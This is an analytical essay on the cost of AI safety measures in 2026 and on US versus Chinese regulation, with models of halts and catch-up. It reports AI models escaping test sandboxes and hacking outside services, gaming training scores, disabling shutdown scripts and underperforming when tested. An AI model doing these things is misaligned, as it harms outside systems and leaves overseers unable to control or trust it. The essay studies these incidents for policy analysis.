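Anthropic disputed the order from the start, arguing that the bypass was narrow and that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It later found in tests that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, American policy kept an American model off the market for 19 days over an ability that a Chinese model also had. But Anthropic is an interested party, and officials had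 fresh evidence that a safeguard on a very capable model could fail and had to act before anyone knew how far the failure went. The episode also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but imposes a small performance tax by flagging more harmless coding requests than before.

Rivals also faced constraints during those weeks. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

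### The training halts of 2026

Most of the halts involved reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts according to its scores. Developers call each task and its scoring system an environment. Many environments now let the model run code or use tools, so a capable model can do damage before it is released.

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune (2026) did not name. In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time. It also halted RL training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing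 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced this on 18 August, does not give the start and end dates of the halt.

The largest planned RL run, for a future version of Astra, waited longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and there is little reason to doubt this, but pausing one kind of training on one group of models for two weeks delays research much less than stopping all of it would.

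Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after its own models gained access to real computer systems during tests. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, though some environments still awaited manual review or a better monitor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had contrasted OpenAI's halt with Anthropic's claim, days earlier, that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue without slowing down. That contrast looks weaker because Anthropic's post described changes made over the previous month, so its pause probably overlapped with the claim.

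Anthropic also paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. Both had resumed by the time of the post. Pausing evaluations can delay any release that depends on their results, but it does not interrupt training.

The same post describes smaller stoppages earlier in the year. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its scoring, and restarted from a saved copy. In April it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software around them. From early April it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off pretraining and RL, and stopped most work on new product features. Most teams met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer. This reassignment probably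 took up more working time than the three lost days of training, but a count of halted training runs would not include it.

OpenAI's next pause was shorter but covered more of its work. In September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped both RL training and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It still intends to train its most capable models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access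 over security risks*.

OpenAI's two RL halts add up to 25 days, not counting the longer wait for the largest run. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models (models anyone can download and run, many of them Chinese) trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. The halts would equal about a fifth of that gap if each halted day had delayed OpenAI's research by a full day, which is unlikely because much of the work continued.

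Permanent measures may end up taking more time than temporary ones. OpenAI now monitors RL training and evaluations that involve tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates the overhead at about 20% of the computing power being monitored. If half of a company's research computing goes into monitored work and it can't get more chips, it can do about 91% of its former research load. Under the square-root rule from Gan's model, its pace drops by nearly 5%, which adds up to a little over half a month in a year, or about the same as a two-week halt every year. The overhead may well shrink, as the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers did between 2025 and 2026.

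### What a two-week or a three-month halt is worth

One way to turn a halt into lost capability is to use the length of task that a model can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the same task. Suppose the longest task that a model finishes half the time doubles every four months, and that on its normal schedule a company would have a model managing 16-hour tasks by some date. If a halt lasts $D$ months and a share $h$ of it holds up research, then on that date the company's model manages

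$16 \times 2^{-hD/4}$ hours.

| Share of the halt that holds up research | After a two-week halt | After a three-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 14.8 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Half | 15.4 hours | 12.3 hours |
| A fifth | 15.7 hours | 14.4 hours |

A two-week halt reduces the length of tasks a developer's models can complete by at most about 8% compared with no halt, a difference that would be hard to detect in ordinary testing. A three-month halt reduces it by about 40% if all work stops, and by 10% if four-fifths of the time goes into work the company needed to do anyway.

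The lower rows hold only if the company has enough other useful work. A company that can't run RL on its best model can pretrain the next one, run small experiments or repair its environments. Repairs may make up for part of the time they take, because a model that practices on a broken task wastes computing power. During Anthropic's April freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for faults such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and scoring that the model could cheat. Two weeks of side work should be easy to find and three months much harder, so $h$ probably rises with the length of the halt. A three-month halt is about six and a half times as long as a two-week one, and I expect it to cause more than six and a half times the delay.

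The companies also put much of the freed effort into safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI shifted resources to safety during the August slowdown. After the September escape, OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents attack its own training environments. It also moved safety and alignment workloads to the new secure systems before other research. These priorities were sensible, and they make the rows with low $h$ less likely for these halts.

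The table also assumes that a company never makes up lost time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has a model in which it makes up some of it, because its stock of chips keeps growing while research is slow. The model covers the same 18-month journey as before, ending in AI that outdoes human scientists. If $x$ is the share of computing power that goes to research, and $x_0$ is its usual value of 50%, the number of months needed, $T$, follows from

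$e^{\gamma T} = 1 + \sqrt{x_0/x}\,\left(e^{18\gamma} - 1\right)$

where $\gamma$ is the growth rate of research capacity, set so that capacity doubles every year. Halving the research share to 25% lengthens the journey only from 18 to 22.1 months. Halving research computing cuts the pace by about 30% to begin with, and the slower company reaches each later stage with more chips.

Under the same equations, a developer that stops completely for the first three months and then resumes at full speed finishes only about 1.1 months late. This is because it skips the months when it has the fewest chips and makes up the work at the end, when it has almost three times its initial research capacity. A two-week halt at the start delays the finish by about five days.

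This result depends on chips continuing to arrive during the halt. A long halt may slow deliveries to a company that pays for its chips from sales, or with money from investors who expect future sales. Gan's model leaves out that link, since the developers in it care only about reaching the end of the race and customers' payments don't affect how much computing power they get.

### When AI does more of the research

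A halt late in Gan's scenario delays the developer far more than an early one. If the three-month halt begins in month 15, the developer finishes about 2.6 months late. The effect on its relative position is larger still. When a developer resumes after a three-month halt at the start, it is about 4% of the whole distance behind an identical developer that never stops. After the same halt from month 15, it is about half the distance behind, because the other developer finishes during the halt.

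The difference comes mainly from Gan's assumption that AI speeds up AI research. By the end of the scenario, a given amount of computing power produces ten times as much progress as at the beginning, though the tenfold figure is illustrative.

Because of the same feedback, restricting internal use delays a developer more as AI speeds up its research. Suppose AI help makes research $m$ times as fast. A developer that goes a month without the AI then loses $1 - 1/m$ of a month's progress. If AI makes researchers 10% faster, the loss is about three days. At double speed it is about 15 days, and at ten times the speed it is 27, nearly the same as stopping research altogether. A rule that limits how a company may use its own models could therefore cause little delay this year and a long delay in a few years, even if its wording stays the same.

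Indirect evidence suggests that $m$ was still fairly low at these companies for much of 2026. In July OpenAI was giving only limited internal access to its longest-running model, so that model can't have been doing much of its research. In August the company expected models to drive most security work "soon", which implies that people were still driving it. In the spring Anthropic had to take 150 engineers off products and shelve most new features to improve its security, which it would hardly have done if AI agents could have done the work alone. Most of this evidence concerns security engineering, which may not be typical of research.

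Other evidence from the same companies suggests the opposite. By early April, Anthropic's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown the access controls and monitoring that companies traditionally rely on. OpenAI's experimental model came up with its own better way to train a small language model on a public benchmark, and people competing for the record then built on it. This was AI research, though on a much smaller scale than a frontier training run.

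## What safety costs does China already place on its own developers?

Chinese law requires more of developers before they release a product than American law does. China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, and the most important one requires companies to test their models and register their services before public release. Most of the duties concern what a public service shows its users, so they delay releases much more than research. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily halted training in 2026, which did delay research.

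### The binding rules, in order

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), begins with the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. These rules cover software that ranks search results, picks videos or fills a news feed. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator. The provider has ten working days after the service starts to file, so the filing itself needn't delay a launch. The provider must also let users switch off personalized recommendations, explain roughly how they work, and offer a restricted mode for minors. It may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

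The rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They cover generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people. Companies that only supply the technology must file, as must those that run the service, according to a 2024 notice reproduced in 站长之家's *网信办发布第四批深度合成服务算法备案信息 小米大语言模型算法等在列*. Companies have to file for small products as well as large models. The list attached to the notice includes a large language model from the phone maker vivo and an algorithm that erases handwriting from scanned pages.

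China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, considers them by far the most consequential of the country's AI rules. He explains in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that their main purpose was to keep chatbots from breaking China's controls on information. Providers must test and register before launch, and afterward they must keep the service from producing prohibited content. The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so such a company can train as large a model as its chips allow without registering it.

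Regulators have since required labels on AI-generated content. In July 2026, rules took effect for human-like interaction services, such as companion chatbots. Sheehan describes these rules as strict and lists psychological harm to users among Beijing's newer concerns. The companion rules affect product design more than the earlier ones did, because companion apps make money from the user attachment that worries regulators.

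### How a company registers a chatbot

For a generative AI service, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The company works out whether its service could sway opinion or mobilize people. A chatbot open to everyone will normally count.
2. It screens its training data for prohibited material.
3. It puts thousands of questions to the model on sensitive political and social topics. Sheehan's examples are "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers must be "correct".
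4. It applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.
5. If the regulators approve, the CAC adds the service to a national register.

A company that builds its product on somebody else's registered model only has to register with the local authorities.

The test needs very little computing power, because a model can answer several thousand questions in an hour or so. The main burdens are writing the questions, judging the answers, cleaning the data and then waiting. The 90% pass mark is also fairly lenient, since a model could give 300 unacceptable answers to 3,000 questions and still pass.

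The CAC doesn't seem to publish how long approval takes. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months in the early days, and that others moved to industrial uses of AI after looking at the requirements. He adds that enforcement has become much more streamlined because regulators have spent years meeting companies and reviewing their tests.

One recent case suggests a much longer wait. Apple completed the registration of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones, on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026). The registration number contains the digits 20250616. If these are the date Apple applied, the process took almost 13 months. However, the article doesn't explain the digits, and an American company adding AI to millions of Chinese phones is not a typical applicant.

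The register shows how many approvals the regulators issue. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 services by the end of 2025. The figures for early 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and the notice that followed it. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) gives the latest total, 1,245 services and 955 applications built on registered models. The row for May to August is the difference between the published totals.

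| Period | Services added | Per month | Applications added | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 330 | 28 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 | 46 | 23 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 36 | 49 | 25 |
| May–August 2026 | 244 | 61 | 201 | 50 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 | 224 | 112 |

Regulators now register services at almost twice the 2025 rate and applications at four times that year's rate. This fits Sheehan's account of smoother enforcement, but the rates don't measure how long applicants wait. An office that approves 67 services a month could take two weeks or a year to process each one, depending on the size of its backlog. The register also doesn't count models or companies, as ABC Color points out, since many services can use the same model.

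### What do content controls cost a model?

Nobody appears to have published scores for a Chinese model before and after content training. The closest evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, which lost little on a general knowledge test after safety training. But that training dealt with harmful requests in general, and training on political answers may affect scores differently.

If the tax comes from overlap between safety and ability, as Young argues, the loss should appear only in some subjects. Avoiding certain statements about the Communist Party probably overlaps very little with algebra or programming, so a mathematics test would show almost no loss. It must overlap more with modern history, law and politics, where a cautious model might also refuse harmless questions. Someone writing a history essay would notice the loss, but a company using the model to write its training code wouldn't,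 and only the company's kind of work affects the pace of AI research.

Screening the training data could do wider damage, because a crude filter removes useful text along with prohibited text. There is no public information on how crude the filters are.

On some work, American safeguards limit models more than Chinese ones do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analyzed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. It found the more tightly restricted American models less useful for this work, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This single case suggests that safeguards reduce performance on different subjects in the two countries, politics for Chinese models and hacking for American ones.

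### Loss of control and Framework 3.0

China's fullest official statement on AI escaping control is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Sheehan and Singer (2025) called it the country's most influential AI standards body in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The committee works under the CAC's guidance and has released a new version of the framework every September since 2024.

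The 2026 version describes models that take system permissions without authorization, deceive the people testing them, hide what they can do or refuse instructions. A box in the text gives cases from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested. In another case, models exploited a flaw in their test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. This sounds very much like the Hugging Face incident, although the box names no company.

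In response, TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI under human control at all times. It is much vaguer about self-improving systems. The framework's preface says that AI has begun to accelerate itself as models recursively improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. That sentence sets no threshold and calls for no halt, so a developer can neither comply with it nor breach it. The framework also makes promoting innovation the first priority.

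Its advice on agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, is more practical. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares it to a personnel department. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves risky operations, and someone revokes the agent's credentials when it is taken out of service. Most of this is ordinary security engineering. It would take some programmers' time and slow down agents that have to wait for approval, but it wouldn't stop a training run.

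Framework 3.0 is voluntary. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry described its contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To* (2026). In an interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng also said the framework isn't compulsory, but added that regulators can use it as a standard when they examine a company. A Chinese developer that depends on the CAC's approval to launch products therefore has good reason to pay attention to it.

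Guidance can also become law. According to OhmyNews, the framework feeds into national standards, which feed into rules for each industry, which companies then build into their own practice. This has already begun for agents. In a May 2026 policy, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at spotting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. The Standard reports that China has started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If it covers agents in training as well as those on sale, it will be the first Chinese rule to apply directly to the kind of work that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026.

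### What Chinese companies do on their own

The best evidence about Chinese companies' safety testing comes from Chinese institutions, and it is unfavorable. CAICT, a state research academy for the telecoms industry, wrote in the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that defenses against AI risks were still at an exploratory stage and that testing was getting harder. In September, CAC official Wang Zhiwei listed gaps in current compliance testing and said he wanted regular professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another official in the same report said the intended system would combine company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

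A regulator has some incentive to describe gaps that would justify more regulation, but this description matches an outside view. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes technical research on frontier safety as relatively new in China and deeply rooted in the United States.

Chinese researchers can still do the work, since Chinese universities produced several of the methods for shrinking the performance tax. Developers also know about the problem. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn in a recent paper that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy".

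How much Chinese developers spend on safety is harder to trace. None of them seems to have published anything like OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring overhead or Anthropic's account of the engineers it moved to security work, though they may still be spending a good deal.

### Which duties slow research?

According to OhmyNews, American proposals focus on how powerful a model is, and Chinese rules on what the AI does. This is mostly right, although TC260 wants regulators to grade risk by a system's level of intelligence as well as by its use and scale.

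The American rules in force are modest. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that sets up voluntary government vetting of powerful models up to 30 days before release, Quaggin reported in *Trump's AI order seeks security safeguards without slowing race with China*. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days. Among state bills, the strictest failed, and the ones that became law largely copy what companies already do, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Proposals for a federal law go further. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a defined procedure for pausing the deployment of a dangerous model, with independent checks that developers meet the standards. OhmyNews lists developer audits, kill switches and a ban on developing superintelligence among the ideas before Congress.

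Whether a duty slows research depends mostly on when it applies, and the table sorts the main ones that way.

| Duty | Status | When it applies | What it mainly slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | Binding in China | Around training | Research, at least the first time |
| Question test and registration | Binding in China | Before public release | Use |
| Content labels, minors' modes, companion-chatbot rules | Binding in China | While the service runs | Use |
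| Government vetting for up to 30 days | Voluntary in the US | Before release | Use |
| Procedure to pause deployment | Proposed in the US | Before or after release | Use |
| Independent monitors inside the company | Proposed by Anthropic | During development | Research, probably a little |
| Ban on developing superintelligence | Proposed in the US | Before training | Research |

American frontier proposals target the most capable models, but several would apply only at release. A 30-day vetting period would delay an American company's release roughly as registration delays a Chinese company's, but for fewer products and a shorter time. One Chinese requirement applies earlier, during research, because a company must screen its data for any model it plans to offer the public. It can reuse the cleaned data and the filters for later models, so the burden should shrink with each one.

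### Does China already pay a comparable tax?

The case that China already places a heavy safety burden on its developers rests on how much its law demands. Sheehan calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and burdensome in the world, and he finds the testing far heavier than anything in either version of Trump's order. Some companies lost months of sales and user feedback. Others gave up on generative AI altogether, so counting delayed launches understates the burden. An American company can release a chatbot without asking permission. On this view, the US could add a good deal of regulation before its developers were as burdened as their Chinese rivals.

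The opposing argument is that these requirements barely affect frontier development. A company can keep training models while it waits for approval. Political question sets don't test whether a model can hack a power station or resist being shut down, which OpenAI and Anthropic spend weeks testing. The document that does discuss such behavior isn't binding, so a company could pass every compulsory test without anyone checking its model for dangerous abilities.

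The formula for the lead shows how both can be partly right. Suppose approval takes three months and delays research by a tenth of that time, or $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ months. A two-week training halt that delays research by half its length sets the company back about 0.23 months. With these made-up shares, the two delays are about equal, even though the approval wait lasts six times as long as the halt. If the wait delays research by only a fiftieth of its length, which is plausible for a lab with plenty of other work, the loss is under two days. A company that waits only for its first service is also delayed just once, while safety work on frontier models recurs with each generation.

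Sheehan points out that Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones during four years of regulation, and he credits talent, capital and computing power more than policy. The rules evidently didn't slow them enough to prevent this, but no one knows how much faster they would have progressed without the rules. On the available evidence, Chinese developers lose more time than American ones to safety requirements on products, and much less to requirements on research.

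Part of the reason may be that Chinese developers haven't yet run into the problems that made American companies stop. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" being discussed in the United States. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could encounter those risks, though he acknowledged the need for balance. Thorbecke, who quotes the remark from Reuters, thinks speeding up is the wrong answer in both countries. Suspicion of American motives makes Xu's view easier to hold. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that state media describe American calls to slow down as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

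Xu's premise may already be out of date. The Standard reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the sandbox (an isolated test environment) in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along with self-improving AI than many in the West realize, partly because its researchers use different words for it. If that is right, Chinese labs will soon face the choice that OpenAI and Anthropic faced in 2026. No Chinese rule yet in force clearly requires them to stop training.

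## How long can a leader slow down before a follower catches up?

If American companies pause for safety and Chinese companies don't, the American lead shrinks, but by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese companies make some of their progress by copying American ones. The more they rely on copying, the smaller the loss. According to the economist Li Gan, a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. That figure assumes that about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

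### How far ahead is the United States?

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of general ability, Chinese models trailed American ones by 7 months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the best public American models on tests of hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking, put two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in mid-2026.

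Eight months is a large gap in ability. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, was 460 points above DeepSeek V4. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. By contrast, Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That figure is a difference in scores, which can look tiny when both countries' models are close to the top of a test.

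Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI's trend lines show it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index from Artificial Analysis on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. CAISI counts only publicly released models, so its estimate leaves out any that American companies keep private.

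### How catch-up works in Gan's model

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives the follower two sources of progress. Its own research adds a steady amount $a$ each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share $\delta$ of whatever capability gap $G$ remains:

$\text{follower's monthly progress} = a + \delta G$

Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because there is a lot to copy, and it fades as the follower gets close. If the leader stops when the gap is $G_0$, the follower draws level after

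$T^* = \dfrac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$ months, where $u = \dfrac{\delta G_0}{a}$

The ratio $u$ compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

The numbers are easier to follow if one unit is what the leader normally achieves in a month. A six-month lead is then a gap of 6, and a follower that is keeping pace also covers one unit a month, so $a + 6\delta = 1$. The second condition comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that a follower about that far behind would need roughly 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Together the two conditions require

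$\dfrac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u} = \dfrac{12}{6} = 2$

which gives $u \approx 3.9$. Diffusion then closes about 13.3% of the gap each month, and the follower's own research adds about 0.203 units. The follower makes a fifth of its progress itself and gets the other four-fifths from the leader.

This follower gains about 0.94 units in the first month after the leader stops, but only about 0.22 in the twelfth, because by then almost nothing is left to copy. Six months into the halt, 31% of the gap remains, whereas simple subtraction would give a gap of zero.

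If the leader restarts at its old speed, the gap widens again. This follower just keeps pace at a gap of 6, and at any smaller gap it has too little to copy to match the leader's speed. The leader regains half of the remaining lost ground about every five months. A two-week halt of all research would close about 7% of the gap. The 2026 halts stopped only part of the companies' research, so by this estimate their effect on the lead was smaller.

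### A permanent slowdown

Suppose constant monitoring and other lasting safety work slow the leader by 10% for good, from 1 unit a month to 0.9. The follower gains on it at first, but as the gap shrinks there is less to copy and the follower slows down too. The gap settles where the follower also covers 0.9 units a month:

$0.203 + 0.133\,G^* = 0.9$, so $G^* \approx 5.25$

The gap shrinks by about 13% and then stays constant. If the leader later stopped altogether, the follower would need $\ln(1 + 0.133 \times 5.25/0.203)/0.133 \approx 11.2$ months to catch up, compared with 12 before. The lead in months falls even less, to about 5.8, because a slower leader takes longer to make the same progress.

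A follower that doesn't need diffusion advances one unit a month on its own. If the leader advances only 0.9 units a month, the follower gains 0.1 units a month and closes the six-unit gap in 60 months, which matches the formula for the lead in the first section. The table gives the same calculation for followers that depend partly on diffusion. All of them start six months behind the leader and initially match its pace.

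| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time if the leader stops (months) | Lead after a permanent 10% slowdown (months) | Slowest pace at which the leader stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.0 | 5.8 | 20% of normal |
| 50% | 8.3 | 5.3 | 50% of normal |
| 25% | 6.9 | 4.0 | 75% of normal |
| None | 6.0 | 0, after 60 months | 100% of normal |

A 10% slowdown shrinks the leader's lead only a little in the first two rows but a lot in the last two. If Gan's assumption is right, the leader could run at a quarter of its normal speed indefinitely and stay ahead, though its lead would be small. If only a quarter of the follower's progress came from diffusion, the follower would eventually overtake a leader running at 70% of its normal speed.

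### One-sided rules in the simulations

These constant speeds leave out the growth in chip stocks and the use of AI to help with AI research. Gan adds both in a simulation of the 18-month journey described earlier, which ends in AI that outdoes human scientists. The follower starts six months behind and moves at full speed throughout, while the leader uses one of several rules. In the simulation, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

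Each run produces a probability of catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The calibration assumes a 75% probability for a leader that races with no rival, so the percentages are illustrative and only the differences between rows mean much. The second column shows the follower's shortest catch-up time during the run. The last two columns differ in whether the danger ends when the first country arrives or continues until both have arrived.

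| Rule for the leader | Shortest catch-up time (months) | Catastrophe, if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe, if the danger lasts until both arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, full speed | 9.9 | 80% | 99% |
| Safety research gets 25% of computing, taken from customers | 9.9 | 57% | 99% |
| Capability research limited to 5% of computing, safety research raised to 25% | 4.5 | 41% | 86% |
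| 12-month pause, with its computing moved to safety research | 0.0 | 29% | 94% |
| Researchers may use only models that are several months old | 3.9 | 87% | 97% |
| Cap on the monthly risk | 1.5 | 97% | 99% |

In the model, a rule that raises safety research from its usual 5% of the leader's computing to 25% does not change the lead if the extra computing comes from customers' share. Capability research still gets its usual half, so the leader advances at the same speed.

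The rules in the bottom two rows slow the leader mostly near the end. The cap on monthly risk applies whenever the danger would exceed a set level, which happens mostly once the leader's models are very capable. The rule about older models slows it most at that stage, because the newest model is then a far better research assistant than one from a few months earlier. Under both rules the leader stays just ahead, but the follower, which has done less safety research, gets close while both have extremely capable systems. The follower's own contribution to the catastrophe probability rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the cap and 36 under the rule about older models.

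If Gan ignores the follower, these two rules look like improvements because they cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% and 68%. A government that judged them only by their effect at home would therefore adopt them, even though they raise the total risk. The 5% limit on capability research does better, partly because it spreads the delay over the whole development process and partly because it comes with much more safety research.

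A 12-month pause leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe if the leader's freed computing goes to safety research, and a 71% chance if it goes to serving customers. Twelve months is about the longest the leader can pause without being overtaken, and after a pause that long it restarts with no lead.

### How far to trust the numbers

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a November 2026 working paper by a single author, Gan, at Texas A&M University. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all of its output. The constant-speed results above follow from the paper's equations, which are simple enough for a reader to check. The inputs are weaker because most of them are assumptions.

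The estimate that China gets 80% of its progress from the United States is also an assumption. Gan derives this diffusion share from the AI Futures Project's two judgments rather than from direct observation, and it changes a lot when they change. With a 12-month catch-up time, the share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if the lead is eight months, which is CAISI's estimate.

In the model, computing doubles every six months whatever the leader earns, so the model probably understates how much the leader would be slowed by the rule that takes computing from customers. That rule cuts customers' share of the leader's computing from 45% to 25%, a 44% loss of the capacity that brings in money. If the lost sales slowed the leader's purchases so that its computing doubled every eight months instead of six, it would finish almost two months late under Gan's equations. This case is hypothetical,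 but it shows that a safety share can leave a lead intact only if someone, perhaps investors or a government, keeps paying for chips.

I also doubt Gan's result on how little capability research a leader needs to keep its lead. In the simulation, 0.85% of the leader's computing is enough, compared with the 50% it normally devotes. Gan gets this result because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at equal capability, a pace the leader could reach with 1.7% of its chips. If the follower really had a tenth of the leader's computing, the minimum under the same equations would be about 5%.

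The second probability column matters more than the first, at least for anyone who doubts that the winner could make the loser's AI safe. If the follower continues to the end, extra safety research by the leader alone barely helps, and the probability stays at 99%. Spreading safety knowledge to the follower helps more. In a separate run, with the leader limited to 7.7% research and 25% safety, the probability falls from 90% to 35% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Diffusion reduces the leader's advantage somewhat, but it can also spread safety methods.

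### How much of China's progress comes from the leader?

Distillation is the most discussed channel. A developer sends large numbers of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't have to discover how to produce them itself. In a joint report in November, members of the House Homeland Security Committee and their colleagues concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. If so, some of the transfer is ordinary business that a crackdown on fake accounts wouldn't stop. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence.

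Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese labs are close behind US labs because of their talent, loopholes in export controls, and large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with these labs and has long supported tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress the loopholes and distillation. It also knows more about distillation than most outsiders because its own models are among the targets.

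Test scores offer some indirect evidence that DeepSeek V4 was trained on another model's answers. A model trained that way should do well on familiar kinds of problem and worse on unfamiliar ones. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored between 96% and 97% on three mathematics competitions, within three points of GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private software test it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%, and on private puzzles that test abstract reasoning it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. These scores fit the pattern, but a developer that trained its model on public tests would get similar scores without copying anyone.

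DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's estimate is larger, at eight months, and is harder to dismiss as selective because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

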